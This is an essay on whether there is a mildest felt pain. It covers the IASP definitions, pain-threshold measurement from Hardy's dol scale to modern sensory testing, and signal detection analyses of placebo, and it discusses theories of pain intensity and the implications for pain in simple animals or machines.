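# The lower bound of pain: whether a mildest felt pain can be identified, and what itches imply about pain in simple systems

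## What a lower bound on pain would be

Pain varies in strength, and at the weak end it becomes hard to tell whether a sensation is a pain at all. A needle prick on a fingertip clearly hurts, if only for a second. A mosquito bite itches; it may sting a little, but mostly it makes a person want to scratch. The seam of a sock presses on a toe, goes unnoticed for an hour, and then becomes irritating enough that the wearer stops to straighten the sock. It is harder to say whether the bite or the seam hurts, and two people with much the same sensation might well answer differently.

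The lower bound of pain is the point, if there is one, at which a sensation becomes strong enough to count as pain. Where it lies bears on which beings can feel pain. If the mildest pain is hardly more than the nuisance of a sock seam, then perhaps a very simple internal structure is enough to produce it, and an insect or a machine might have one. That inference depends on several claims, some about sensation, some about nervous systems and one about ethics. Distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

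### Pain, nociception and unpleasantness

Since 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) has defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that either accompanies tissue damage, whether actual or only potential, or is "resembling" an experience that does. The World Health Organization had adopted the IASP's earlier definition. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes how a 14-person task force settled on the new wording over nearly two years.

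Both halves of the definition matter at the mild end. Pain has to be unpleasant, so a prick that a person merely notices is not a pain. A note to the IASP's 1979 definition gave pricking as its example of a sensation that resembles pain but should not be called pain unless it is unpleasant. Raja and colleagues report that the task force kept the reference to tissue damage to distinguish pain from other bad experiences, such as nausea, itch and dizziness. The task force therefore meant the definition to exclude a mosquito bite that only itches.

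It is less clear whether the wording achieves this. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, object that the IASP has never defined "tissue damage", and that the word "resembling" leaves open whether the person having the experience or the clinician observing it should judge the resemblance. They have in mind chronic pain, where the patient is certain and the doctor can find nothing wrong. The problem is stranger with the sock seam, because the person having the experience may be unsure too.

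Nociception is the detection by nerves of stimuli that damage the body or threaten to. When a hand touches a hot pan, nerve endings called nociceptors respond, signals travel to the spinal cord, and the arm pulls back. IASP's *Pain Terms* (2011) lists such withdrawal reflexes and raised blood pressure as possible consequences of nociception, and adds that all of this can happen without a sensation of pain. Felt pain is the experience, not the injury, the nerve signal or the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pain* shows that people ordinarily use the word "pain" for the experience rather than the state of the body. They would say that an amputee with an aching phantom limb is in pain, but that a man whose damaged thigh is fully anaesthetised is not.

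According to the notes to the 2020 definition, pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons, so a worm's recoil from heat does not by itself show that the worm is in pain. The notes also state that an inability to communicate does not rule out pain, in a human or in any other animal. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner tie pain more closely to nociception, which they argue is necessary for pain but not sufficient. If they are right, and if nociception requires the nerves and immune cells they describe, then a machine without these could not be in pain.

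Unpleasantness is the felt badness of a sensation. The IASP makes it part of what pain is, but some philosophers think pain can occur without it. Their main evidence is pain asymbolia, a rare neurological condition in which people say they feel pain but seem not to mind it. In *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, Duval and Klein (2025) defend the standard reading of the condition, on which these people feel pain without its usual emotional and motivating element. On that reading, the mildest pain might be the faintest sensation with the right quality, whether or not it bothers anyone, whereas the IASP's definition would also require it to be unpleasant. The IASP's taxonomists conceded that the line between unpleasant and not unpleasant could be difficult to draw when they classified abnormal sensations on that basis.

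*Reconsidering the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain* (Cohen, Quintner and van Rysewyk, 2018) collects complaints that the word "unpleasant" trivialises severe pain, though for the feel of a sock seam it is, if anything, a strong word. In 2019 the task force proposed replacing it with "aversive" and asked for comments on the draft. The 808 responses, from 46 countries, were almost evenly divided (41.7% satisfied, 41.5% dissatisfied). Some respondents found "aversive" hard to understand or translate. Others pointed out that people, such as athletes, do not always avoid a pain they find unpleasant. The task force went back to "unpleasant". Raja and colleagues explain that "aversive" means a bad feeling that also changes what one is motivated to do. The choice matters for mild pain because, under the definition the IASP adopted, a sensation can be a pain without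 motivating anyone to do anything about it.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Any being that feels unpleasant pain is sentient, but a sentient being might enjoy warmth or suffer from nausea and never feel pain.

### Four different minimums

"The minimum of pain" can mean at least four things, and an argument that switches between them may be invalid without anyone noticing.

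One kind of lower bound is the stimulus threshold, the weakest heat, pressure or electric current that a person reports as painful. It is a measure of what is applied to the skin, in units such as degrees or kilopascals. Researchers who measure sensation usually set it at the level at which people feel half of the stimuli as painful. The IASP defines the pain threshold as the minimum intensity of a *stimulus* that a person perceives as painful, but according to the note under that definition, the threshold is "really the experience of the patient" and the stimulus "cannot be a measure of pain".

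The note refers instead to the least pain, the lowest felt intensity at which a sensation still counts as pain, which a thermometer can't measure. Sunburn shows why this needs a different name from the stimulus threshold. The touch of a shirt can hurt burned skin, so the stimulus threshold has dropped a long way. But that doesn't mean the person can now feel milder pains than before, since the shirt may hurt a good deal.

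There could even be a stimulus threshold and no least pain. A formula from the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth makes this easy to see, although Edgeworth was writing about pleasure. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, sets out the version of 1877, in which the pleasure π that a being gets from an amount of stimulus y is

π = k × (f(y) − f(β)).

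Here β is the threshold, the lowest amount of stimulus that gives any sense of pleasure. The factor k is the being's capacity for pleasure, and f is a function that keeps rising, but more and more slowly, as the stimulus grows. When the stimulus y equals β, pleasure is zero. If f is continuous, a stimulus slightly above β gives a pleasure as close to zero as one likes, so the stimulus has a definite threshold but there is no smallest pleasure above it. Two years later, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, Edgeworth counted pleasures up from zero in "just-perceivable increments". Counted this way, one step above zero would be a smallest pleasure. Pain, too, could be treated either as continuous or as rising from zero in just-perceivable steps.

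In *Imperativism and Pain Intensity*, Klein and Martínez come close to claiming that there is a mildest pain. They defend an imperative theory, on which a pain is a command from the body such as "protect this part". In a footnote they call very speculative, they suggest that a pain might be "vanishingly mild" but could never have zero intensity, because the whole point of such a sensation is to motivate, and a pain of zero intensity would not. This sets a lower bound on pain intensity, but they don't say that any pain is the mildest.

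A third minimum is the simplest system, animal or machine, that can feel pain of any strength. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works partly on animal welfare, is reasonably confident that mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and most fish feel pain that matters morally, and is unsure about invertebrates. The simplest systems don't necessarily have the mildest pains. Humans feel very mild pains despite having very complex brains, and a simple animal that feels anything might feel it strongly. In a study of how intensely different animals feel, Rethink Priorities judged it unlikely that any species has only extraordinarily mild feelings, but acknowledged that no good objective measure of such intensity exists yet.

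Another possible lower bound is the least pain that matters morally, and philosophers have put it in very different places. Brill observes that one of David Benatar's arguments in *Better Never to Have Been* appears to imply that any life is a net harm to the person living it, even if the only bad thing in it is a "single pin-prick". Edgeworth counts every just-perceivable step, at least for pleasure, and treats ten steps in one person for an hour as worth the same as one step in each of ten people for an hour. Justin Klocksiem sets the threshold higher. According to a summary by the Center for Reducing Suffering, which studies the ethics of suffering, he holds that an absolute threshold separates "discomfort" from "genuine pain", so value changes abruptly there even though intensity rises gradually. Someone who agreed with Klocksiem could grant that the sock seam is unpleasant and still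 deny that it belongs on the same moral scale as a burn.

Edgeworth's formula also shows a risk in reasoning about these last two minimums. Edgeworth set the capacity k by a being's place in the "order of evolution", which ranked a gorilla below a human and also, as Baccini stresses, some groups of humans below others. The formula contains no method for measuring k, so the ranking of who feels more was an assumption, though it looked like a result. Anyone who assigns faint feelings to simple creatures because they are simple can also mistake an assumption for a result.

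### An argument in five steps

With the four minimums apart, the inference from mild pain to pain in simple systems looks like this:

1. There is a least pain, a lowest felt intensity at which a sensation still counts as pain.
2. The mark of a least pain is that a stimulus seizes attention and prompts care of the body. Whatever does both is at least a least pain.
3. Itches, or sensations barely stronger than itches, meet that mark.
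4. Simple systems can meet it too.
5. So simple systems may have pain that matters morally.

This argument is a reconstruction meant to make the premises explicit, not the thesis of any one author. Some authors support parts of it, or come close to doing so. Edgeworth supported the idea of a smallest step of feeling (step 1), though his steps were steps of pleasure.

Several writers come close to supporting step 2, on attention and bodily care, but they describe only what pains typically do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people feel a pain somewhere in the body, their attention and "nursing behavior" go to that place. Klein and Martínez write that a stronger pain in the foot will, other things equal, make a person give up more activities and tend the foot more urgently. Wright's 2011 definition, which Raja and colleagues list among several rivals, describes pain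 as an unpleasant sensation that evolved to motivate behaviour that limits tissue damage or promotes recovery. It does not follow that any state which does these things is a pain, and the argument relies on that stronger claim.

Klein and Martínez support part of the argument, but their view of itches is a problem for the rest. They hold that itches command scratching and pains command protection, which would make an itch a different kind of sensation from pain, not a weak form of it. Yet an itch draws attention, and scratching is a way of attending to the body. If they are right, an itch meets the mark in step 2 without being a pain, so the mark is too broad. A defender of the argument could reply that an itch is a pain, or could rely instead on the "barely stronger" sensations that step 3 also allows. The choice depends on what an itch is, and theories of itch differ on that.

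The phrase "seizes attention" is also ambiguous. It can describe an experience, as when a seam that went unnoticed comes to occupy the wearer's mind, or only a change in processing, as when a device drops one task to deal with a fault in its casing. On the first reading, step 4 assumes that simple systems have experiences, which is most of what the argument was supposed to establish. On the second, step 4 is easy to satisfy, but step 2 then needs an explanation of why a change in processing would hurt.

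Each step can fail on its own, with different results. If pains shade off without a mildest one, there is no minimal case for a simple system to match, and one would have to ask what makes a sensation a pain at any strength. If attention and bodily care do not mark pain, an animal that wipes acid from its skin shows that it can protect its skin, but this does not settle whether it feels pain. If itches and similar sensations do not meet the standard for pain, the argument loses its everyday evidence that so little is enough, although simple systems might still meet a higher standard. If simple systems cannot meet the standard, perhaps because even a faint feeling requires complex machinery, then even slight pains occur only in complex systems. And if the least pain is too slight to matter morally, a simple system could be in pain without giving anyone a reason to act.

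## Measuring the point at which a stimulus begins to hurt

The stimulus threshold is the only one of the four minimums that can be read off an instrument. Neurologists measure it to look for nerve damage, and pharmacologists in the 1940s measured it to test painkillers. If the threshold also marked the mildest pain, the first step of the argument would only require looking up a number in a table.

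### Taking a threshold today

Clinics and laboratories use quantitative sensory testing, in which an examiner applies stimuli of known strength and a person reports what they feel. *Quantitative Sensory Testing Identifies Altered Thermal and Pain Processing in Trigeminal Neuralgia* describes how examiners measured heat pain thresholds in patients with a facial pain disorder, following a standard German protocol. They held a thermode, a small plate with an adjustable temperature, against the skin. The plate began at 32 °C, roughly skin temperature, and warmed by 1 °C each second. The patient pressed a button as soon as the warmth turned into pain. The examiners ran the test three times and averaged the temperatures.

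In this test, a device heats the skin steadily until the person presses a button to report pain. The threshold is recorded to a fraction of a degree, but it includes the warming that occurs during the person's reaction time. At 1 °C per second, taking half a second to decide and press adds half a degree to the measured threshold.

For pressure, the examiner presses an algometer, a gauge with a small blunt tip, steadily harder against the body until the person says it has begun to hurt. In healthy adults this usually happens at tens of newtons per square centimetre (10 N/cm² is 100 kilopascals), depending on the part of the body.

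The temperature at which heat begins to hurt varies considerably between people. For the top of the foot, *Foot dorsum thermal quantitative sensory testing thresholds in healthy Vietnamese adults* gives a median heat pain threshold of 44.74 °C, with the middle half of the group between 43.65 and 45.87 °C. The reference range, which leaves out the most extreme 2.5% at each end, ran from 41.12 to 47.79 °C. On the German ramp, a person at the bottom of that range would press the button after about nine seconds and a person at the top after about sixteen. Because the sample was small, the lower limit is uncertain by almost 4 degrees. The same group first noticed warmth at 39.17 °C on average, so the plate felt warm or hot without hurting over a range of more than 5 degrees.

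Pain thresholds also vary with age, sex and the patch of skin tested. *Reference Values of Joint‐Specific Pressure Pain Thresholds in Healthy Male Individuals* (Tomschi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) uses pressure thresholds from 407 men to calculate separate norms for eight places, including both knees, the breastbone and the forehead, and for men of different ages, body mass and amounts of recent pain. *Age-, gender- and body site-specific reference values of thermal Quantitative Sensory Testing* (Cosentino, Antoniazzi and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of 84 Italians aged 20 to 76, done because one heating device had no published norms of this kind. *The normative values of pain thresholds in healthy Taiwanese* (Pan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) aims to fill a similar gap for Taiwan. Laboratories need separate norms because there is no single temperature or pressure at which human skin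 begins to hurt.

### The dol

In 1940, Hardy, Wolff and Goodell at the New York Hospital thought they had found something close to a mildest felt pain. In *Studies on Pain. A New Method for Measuring Pain Threshold*, they focused a 1,000-watt lamp on a patch of the subject's forehead. They blackened the skin with India ink so that it would absorb all the radiation whatever its colour. A shutter attached to a pendulum let the light through for exactly three seconds. If the subject felt no pain, they turned the lamp up and tried again 30 to 60 seconds later. At the threshold, the subject felt the heat swell and end in a "distinct, sharp stab of pain". They then put a radiometer where the forehead had been and measured the strength of the light.

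The three researchers served as their own subjects and took measurements daily for about a year. Their average thresholds were 0.229, 0.231 and 0.233 gram calories per second per square centimetre of skin. Half of each person's readings were within 2% of that person's average, and none differed from it by more than 12%. Mood made no consistent difference, but other strong sensations raised the threshold. Striking a metal plate behind the subject's head raised it by 14 to 32%, and severe pain elsewhere in the body raised it by as much as 35%.

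The threshold was so steady that it seemed possible to measure stronger pains in steps above it. In *Studies on Pain* (1947), Hardy, Wolff and Goodell exposed themselves to a standard stimulus and then to three test stimuli, and judged from memory whether each test stimulus hurt less than the standard, more, or the same. They defined one just noticeable difference as the smallest difference that a subject recognised in two trials out of three. Near the threshold, which they put at 220 millicalories (thousandths of a gram calorie), this difference was about 7 millicalories, or 3%.

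If every step is 3% larger than the one before, the stimulus after n steps is

I = 220 × 1.03ⁿ

and the number of steps from 220 up to 320 millicalories is ln(320/220) ÷ ln(1.03), or about 12.7. Hardy and colleagues counted 13. Above 320 the steps became much coarser. At 3% there would have been about 25 more of them between 320 and 680 millicalories, but they found 8. At 680 they reached what they called the ceiling pain, beyond which stronger heat did not hurt more. That made 21 steps in all. Outside the best experimental conditions people could not tell apart stimuli closer than two steps, so the researchers took two steps as their unit and named it the dol. The worst pain the lamp could produce was therefore 10½ dols. The first dol above the threshold took 14 extra millicalories and the tenth took 85.

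There was little evidence for the top of the scale. Stimuli above 500 millicalories damaged the skin, so the researchers moved from the forehead to the forearm, where blisters were easier to look after. Only three of the five people who compared 480 with 680 millicalories felt a difference. Hardy and Javert later tried to use dols outside the laboratory. In *Studies on Pain*, they asked 13 women in labour to match the pain of their contractions against heat on the back of the hand. The heat again damaged skin, giving one woman second-degree burns. When a patient became distracted or stopped cooperating, her reports could jump by three to five dols.

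The scale was more consistent at lower intensities. Hardy, Wolff and Goodell (1948), in *Studies on Pain*, gave people an 8-dol pain and then asked them to rate other pains as fractions of it. If dols measure felt intensity, a 4-dol pain should feel half as strong, and on average it did. Seventy medical students who were new to the task also came within about a dol on average, which makes it less likely that the result came from the three researchers knowing what answer they wanted. Four of the students could hardly tell the intensities apart at first, and often called a 1-dol pain 6 dols or the reverse.

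The threshold the scale was built on was the bigger problem. In *Variations in Cutaneous and Visceral Pain Sensitivity in Normal Subjects*, Chapman and Jones used nearly the same lamp method on 200 people aged 10 to 85. Each person's threshold varied by only 2 to 6% under standard conditions, but thresholds across people ranged from 0.175 to 0.462 gram calories, or from 40% below the average to 50% above it. Hardy's group had reported a range of 15% above or below the average in 150 people. Chapman and Jones also found that ordinary doses of morphine shifted the threshold by no more than the differences between people, which is a difficulty for a method intended to test painkillers.

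Chapman and Jones's average threshold was 305 millicalories, far above the 220 at which Hardy's scale begins. On that scale, 305 millicalories is between 5½ and 6 dols, more than halfway to the top. The comparison is rough, because Hardy and colleagues meant the scale only for skin with a threshold of 220, but it shows how much the measured threshold depends on which sensation an experimenter counts as the first pain. Hardy and colleagues attributed the gap to Chapman and Jones waiting for a burning quality, which begins at about 320 millicalories, instead of accepting the first faint prick. This does not fit Chapman and Jones's own description very well, since the sensations they accepted included a "needle prick".

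Chapman and Jones treated the sensation of a sharp jab as the pain threshold. They asked neutral questions ("What did you feel?") during the tests and did not use the word "pain" until afterwards, when they asked whether the jab was actually painful. Ninety per cent of people thought it was a form of pain. For the rest, the measured pain threshold was a sensation they would not have called a pain. Chapman and Jones had already excluded anyone who never recognised the jab.

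By 1950 more than twenty research teams had published results from the lamp, by then called the "dolorimeter". Tousignant (2011), in *The Rise and Fall of the Dolorimeter*, describes how the main funding for painkiller research then moved to the clinical trials of the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, who asked patients after surgery how much relief they had. Beecher argued that a momentary prick in a laboratory was too unlike the pain of a frightened person in a sickbed. Nizami and Barnes (2022), in *Discrediting the “Discrediting” of Psychophysics*, point out that he was objecting to testing drugs with the lamp and never refuted the dol scale itself. They also quote Tousignant's finding that other laboratories had difficulty reproducing the consistent thresholds of Hardy's group. This difficulty is the more serious problem for identifying the lower bound of pain, because any doubt about where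 the threshold is affects every value measured from it.

Even a perfectly reproducible dol would not have measured the least pain, because Hardy and colleagues gave the threshold sensation the value 0, "meaning simply the beginning of the sensory scale". A sharp stab that the subject reported as pain therefore had an intensity of zero dols. The scale could measure how far other pains lay above that stab, but not how strong the stab itself was. Whether felt intensity has a true zero is a separate question.

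### The sensation and the decision to call it pain

If a person calls a plate at 45 °C painful on one run and merely hot on the next, the sensation may have changed because the skin had warmed or the person's attention had wandered. The sensation may also have been the same, with the person stricter the second time about what to call pain. A pain threshold depends on both the sensation and the person's standard for calling it pain. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to describe how observers pick out faint signals from noise, is a way to separate them.

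In this theory, the internal effect of a stimulus varies from trial to trial in a bell-shaped distribution, and a stronger stimulus has a higher average effect. The person answers "painful" when the effect exceeds a level called the criterion. The distance between the average effects of two stimuli, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the person can tell the two stimuli apart, wherever they set the criterion.

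Take a weaker stimulus with an average effect of 0 and a stronger one with an average of 1.5, so that d′ = 1.5. If the criterion is c, then

P("painful" for the stronger) = Φ(1.5 − c)

P("painful" for the weaker) = Φ(−c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With the criterion at 0.5, the person calls the stronger stimulus painful on 84% of trials and the weaker on 31%. If the person becomes more cautious and moves the criterion to 1.0, the figures drop to 69% and 16%. An experimenter who looked only at reports of pain would conclude that both stimuli now hurt less often. But d′, which the experimenter can recover by converting each percentage back into standard deviations and subtracting, is 1.5 in both cases. The person tells the two stimuli apart exactly as well as before.

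The shift would also change the measured threshold. Suppose the two stimuli are 44 °C and 45.5 °C, and the average effect rises evenly between them. The threshold is the temperature that the person calls painful half the time, which is where the average effect equals the criterion. It would rise from 44.5 to 45 °C, although nothing had changed in the person's skin or nerves.

In 1969 the psychologist W. Crawford Clark applied this method to placebos. He gave volunteers an inert substance, described it as a strong painkiller, and tested them with heat. They called fewer of the stimuli painful, so by the usual measure their pain threshold had gone up, but their d′ had not changed. Clark concluded that the placebo had made people less willing to call a sensation painful without making them less sensitive to heat.

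Gary Rollman objected in 1977 that a shift in the criterion might reflect a real change in pain. If the criterion in the example above stays at 0.5 but the placebo dulls both sensations by half a standard deviation, their averages become 1.0 and −0.5. The person then calls the stronger stimulus painful on Φ(0.5) = 69% of trials and the weaker on Φ(−1.0) = 16%, and d′ is still 1.5. These numbers are the same as before, so the data cannot distinguish a person who hurts less from one who has become more reluctant to say "pain". A drug that reduced every pain by the same amount would therefore appear in this analysis as a shift in the criterion.

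I think Rollman's objection succeeds against Clark's conclusion.

An unchanged d′ is no evidence against the placebo having dulled the pain, but it does not establish that the placebo did so. A high d′ is not evidence of pain, since people can tell two painless temperatures apart.

People who rate the same stimulus differently probably differ in what they feel, not only in how they describe it. *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* grouped participants by how strongly they rated heat. The least sensitive group needed a larger increase in temperature before they reliably rated a stimulus as more intense than one at 43 °C. If they had felt the same as everyone else and only chosen lower numbers, they would have had no obvious reason to discriminate less well. This supports the view that ratings largely track experience, but it does not show at what rating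 pain begins.

Experimenters often define the point at which a stimulus begins to hurt in their instructions to volunteers. On the scale in *Generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior based on de novo categorical knowledge*, a 2 is a stimulus that is not yet painful but is "beginning to be unpleasant", and pain starts at 3. This leaves room for sensations that are unpleasant but not painful, so a mildly annoying sock seam would be a 2. In *Slow Temporal Summation of Pain for Assessment of Central Pain Sensitivity*, ratings from 0 to 19 out of 100 stand for warmth, and pain starts at 20. In *Peripheral signaling pathways contributing to non-histaminergic itch in humans*, Fiebig, Leibl and colleagues (2023) told volunteers to give a 1 to the slightest sensation they would call pain, and gave the tug of a few body hairs as an example, so a volunteer who might have hesitated over such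 a tug would know to count it as pain.

### Nerve fibres that fire without pain

Nerve recordings do not depend on what people choose to call pain. In microneurography, a researcher inserts a fine needle electrode through the skin into a nerve of an awake person and records the impulses of single fibres while the person reports what they feel. If nociceptors began to fire exactly when people began to report pain, the start of firing would mark a pain threshold without relying on anyone's judgement of what counts as pain.

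Nociceptors begin firing before a stimulus hurts. Jan van Hees and Jan Gybels, who recorded from people's nerve fibres in the 1970s and early 1980s, found that heat could make the slow-conducting nociceptors called C fibres fire at a few tenths of an impulse per second without causing pain. People reported pain when the rate was higher. *Central sensitization and pain hypersensitivity* draws on later recordings to show that pinpricks also activate nociceptors in the skin, yet most people feel them as sharp and not painful. Even after researchers had made the surrounding skin more sensitive, so that the pricks felt stronger, people did not always find them painful. This makes sense, since a warning of damage is most useful before the damage occurs.

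Nociceptors therefore respond to some stimuli that are too weak to hurt. Even a fibre that fires strongly does not always contribute to pain. Fiebig and colleagues note that the C fibres needed to set the heat pain threshold also respond strongly to the hairs of the cowhage plant, which cause intense itching. Whether an impulse contributes to pain depends on how many other fibres are firing, the pattern of their firing, and how the spinal cord and brain process the signals. Recordings from an animal's nociceptors could therefore suggest pain when the animal feels none.

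Behaviour tends to place the pain threshold too high. Besides asking their 200 subjects what they felt, Chapman and Jones watched for the first tightening at the corner of the eye. On average, people winced at a heat about 20% stronger than the one they first reported as a sharp jab. The most reactive person winced at the same heat as their first report, and the least reactive at 50% above it. Few could hold back a wince by trying. An observer of an animal that cannot describe its sensations has only signs like the wince to go on, and could miss the mildest pains.

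### From the threshold to the least pain

A pain threshold sets an upper limit on the strength of the mildest pain. If a person sincerely calls the sensation at 44.7 °C a pain, then the mildest pain that person can feel, if there is one, is no stronger than that sensation and may be much weaker. Hardy's lamp produced a feeling of heat and then a sharp stab, which is unlikely to be the mildest pain there is. Sore muscles or a tight shoe may hurt less than anything the lamp could produce at its threshold.

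The pain threshold is hard to find when pain comes on gradually. Chapman and Jones also passed a balloon into the lower oesophagus of 29 people and slowly inflated it. Everyone could report when a feeling of fullness began. As the balloon grew, some people felt oppression, others heartburn, a cramping ache or a stab, but fullness gave way to these feelings so gradually that they could not say exactly when the change started. Chapman and Jones gave up measuring a pain threshold there and recorded the onset of fullness instead.

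## Whether felt pain has a smallest intensity

When Chapman and Jones inflated a balloon inside people, the pain may have begun at a definite moment that those people missed, or there may have been no such moment. If there was one, the pain could have started at some minimum strength or grown from almost nothing.

This leaves three possibilities for the lower bound of pain. Pain may have a smallest intensity, as a currency has a smallest coin. It may fade towards zero without a smallest value, as pleasure does in Edgeworth's formula. Or the boundary of pain may be vague, so that some sensations are neither clearly pains nor clearly something else. The boundary could be vague even if sensations come in definite steps, because it may be vague which steps count as pain.

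Pain could have a smallest intensity even if it increases continuously. Some dimmer switches turn a lamp on at a visible glow and brighten it smoothly from there, so the lamp has a dimmest setting but no next-dimmest one.

### Intensity as a ranking

Klein and Martínez believe that pains are commands from the body. If they are right, pains do not measure anything in the way a thermometer measures temperature, so a greater pain can't be explained as a higher reading. The philosopher Adam Pautz has asked what in a command could make one pain roughly twice as great as another. Klein and Martínez answer with a general account of what makes one command more intense than another.

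They start from the command "Raise money for Oxfam!" It can mean that any amount will do, or that the more the listener raises, the better. A single pound satisfies the command on either reading, so a list of the outcomes that satisfy it cannot capture the difference. Klein and Martínez therefore give a command two parts,

⟨W, ≿⟩

where W is the set of possible outcomes that satisfy the command and ≿ is a ranking of all possible outcomes, including those in which the listener disobeys. On the second reading, outcomes with more money for Oxfam rank higher within W.

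A command gets its intensity from how it ranks obedience against other things. Klein and Martínez's example is Autovon, a Cold War telephone network for use during a nuclear attack, which let callers choose a priority for each call. If a "flash" call needed the line, the network cut off a "routine" one. Both calls were orders to make a connection, but even the routine call's ranking put the flash call's connection above its own. One command is more intense than another when both commands' rankings put obeying the first above obeying the second. On this account, a burned hand hurts more than a rubbing sock because both pains' rankings put attending to the hand first.

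Two commands to do the same thing cannot compete with each other, so Klein and Martínez compare their intensity by ranking each against a third command. Suppose a prophet and a pastor both tell a sinner to repent, the sooner the better. The prophet's command is more intense if the pastor would let the sinner move a car out of a fire lane first and the prophet would not. Similarly, a mild ache in the foot might rank below finishing a conversation, while a worse ache in the same foot might rank above it.

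All of this requires only that pains can be ranked from better to worse, and in the speculative footnote mentioned earlier, Klein and Martínez argue that pain intensity may have no more structure than this ranking. They reason that one pain could be twice as strong as another only if the scale had a zero, which would be a pain with no intensity. That would be very odd, since a person with no intensity of pain isn't in pain.

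Ranking pains by intensity requires no zero, because the order does not depend on the particular numbers used as labels. Someone who labels three pains 1, 2 and 3 could relabel them 5, 6 and 90 without changing their order. Saying that one pain is twice as intense as another does require a fixed zero, because the ratio stays the same only under a change of unit, x → kx. Adding 10 to every label would turn 2 and 4 into 12 and 14, so the second would no longer be twice the first.

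The footnote is a weak argument against ratios, though, because a ratio scale needs absence to count as zero but doesn't need an example of the thing at zero. No stick has zero length, yet one stick can be twice as long as another. Klein and Martínez note that a similar argument would apply to many other sensations, which researchers more often treat as having ratios. This objection doesn't affect the more modest claim that every pain has some intensity, but that claim is compatible with pains that get milder without end.

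Their model also allows for a mildest pain, although they do not say so. A command to straighten a sock could rank straightening it below every other goal the wearer might have, however trivial, but above leaving it alone when nothing else is at stake. No command could be less intense, because a weaker one would rank obedience and disobedience equally and so would not command anything. Nobody knows whether any real pain is like this. If every mild pain outranks some trivial goal, and there is always a more trivial one, then there is no mildest pain.

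### Judging one pain to be twice another

People do judge ratios of pain when an experimenter asks them to. Price, McGrath and colleagues (1983), in *The validation of visual analogue scales as ratio scale measures*, heated the forearms of chronic pain patients and healthy volunteers for five seconds at a time, at 43, 45, 47, 48, 49 and 51 °C. Each person rated how intense the heat felt, and separately how bad it felt, on a visual analogue scale, which is a line on which people mark a point. The ratings fitted power functions of the form

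rating = a × Sⁿ

where S is the strength of the stimulus and a is a constant. The exponent n was 2.1 for intensity and 3.8 for unpleasantness. The curves also predicted people's separate estimates of the ratio between two stimuli, such as 47 and 49 °C.

If these curves held as S approached zero, there would be no smallest pain intensity, since Sⁿ can get as close to zero as one likes. Unpleasantness would fade faster than intensity. Halving S would leave 23% of the intensity but only 7% of the unpleasantness, so a faint pain might still be quite noticeable when it was barely unpleasant.

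It is doubtful that the curves hold at such low intensities. In *How should we use the visual analogue scale (VAS) in rehabilitation outcomes?* (2012), Price, Staud and Robinson defended the ratio scale, citing five studies in which people's judgements of ratios agreed with their marks on the line. They also hold that the scale has a zero point. Kersten, Küçükdeveci and Tennant replied that the heat experiments covered only a few degrees, and that extrapolating from them to a whole scale is a classic error. They argue that the line only puts pains in order, and that a small movement near its ends stands for a much larger change in pain than the same movement in the middle. A mildest pain would be at the lower end, so the disagreement is greatest where it matters for this question. Even if the scale has a true zero, that point marks the absence of pain, and there could still be a gap between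 it and the mildest pain.

Klein and Martínez repeat W. Hall's 1981 objection that a task asking for ratios presupposes that people can judge them, and that a power function can fit almost any steadily rising curve. They also show how ratios could arise from a ranking alone. Suppose that $1 is just enough to make someone as willing to keep one pain as to be rid of it, and that another pain would take $2. The second pain is then twice as intense in a definite sense, although the number rests only on a ranking of outcomes. This could explain why people say that one pain is twice another but would struggle to say that their hunger is twice as intense as a pain. It also means that consistent ratio judgements do not show that pain intensity is a quantity like length.

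### Pain as too much of any sensation

Klein and Martínez treat pain as a distinct kind of sensation with its own kind of message. The intensive theory of pain, an older view that the German neurologist Wilhelm Erb stated explicitly in 1874, holds that any sensation becomes pain when the stimulation is strong enough. If Erb was right, the mildest pain is a sensation of heat, pressure or light that has only just become too strong, rather than a faint sensation.

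*Pain: History and Present Status* (Dallenbach, 1939) describes a fierce three-sided dispute over the theory between 1886 and 1896. Most philosophers thought of pain as the opposite of pleasure, a feeling rather than a sensation. Many physiologists thought it was a separate sense with its own nerves. They could cite Schiff's 1858 animal experiments, in which cutting the grey matter of the spinal cord abolished pain but not touch, and cutting the white matter abolished touch but not pain. In the early 1880s, Magnus Blix and Alfred Goldscheider also found separate spots on the skin for warmth, cold, pressure and pain.

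Blix and Goldscheider both changed their minds about what the spots meant. Goldscheider at first doubted that pain had its own nerves, accepted the idea by 1885 and gave it up in the 1890s because of an experiment Bernhard Naunyn had done on patients with tabes dorsalis, a disease of the spinal cord. Naunyn touched them with something like a hair, too lightly for them to feel any one touch on its own. When the touches came 60 to 600 times a second, the patients felt pain within 6 to 20 seconds, and it soon became unbearable. This suggested that pain was a sum of stimuli that were each too weak to notice.

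By 1896 there was strong evidence against the intensive theory. When experimenters stimulated the retina, even strongly, people saw light but felt no pain unless the stimulus also reached the surrounding tissue. Warm and cold spots on the skin produced only warmth or cold, even when experimenters burned them with a red-hot wire. Under light chloroform, patients could feel the slightest touch but no pain. The cornea seemed to produce only pain, and a patch inside the cheek produced none. The psychologist Edward Titchener wrote in 1896 that excessive stimulation of any sense organ causes pain, but two years later his new textbook listed pain as a sensation alongside pressure, heat and cold.

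Gray (2014), in *Pain, Perception, and the Sensory Modalities*, accepts that pain has its own nerve fibres but thinks the intensive theory doesn't need to deny this. On Gray's version of the theory, the role of pain is to indicate that the stimuli a person senses have passed "a significant level of intensity", whichever sense they belong to. Heat is the clearest case. As the skin warms above its normal 30 to 36 °C, warmth receptors respond more and more strongly. At about 44 °C their response drops sharply, nociceptors begin to respond, and the person feels pain instead of warmth. Something similar happens with cold at about 18 °C.

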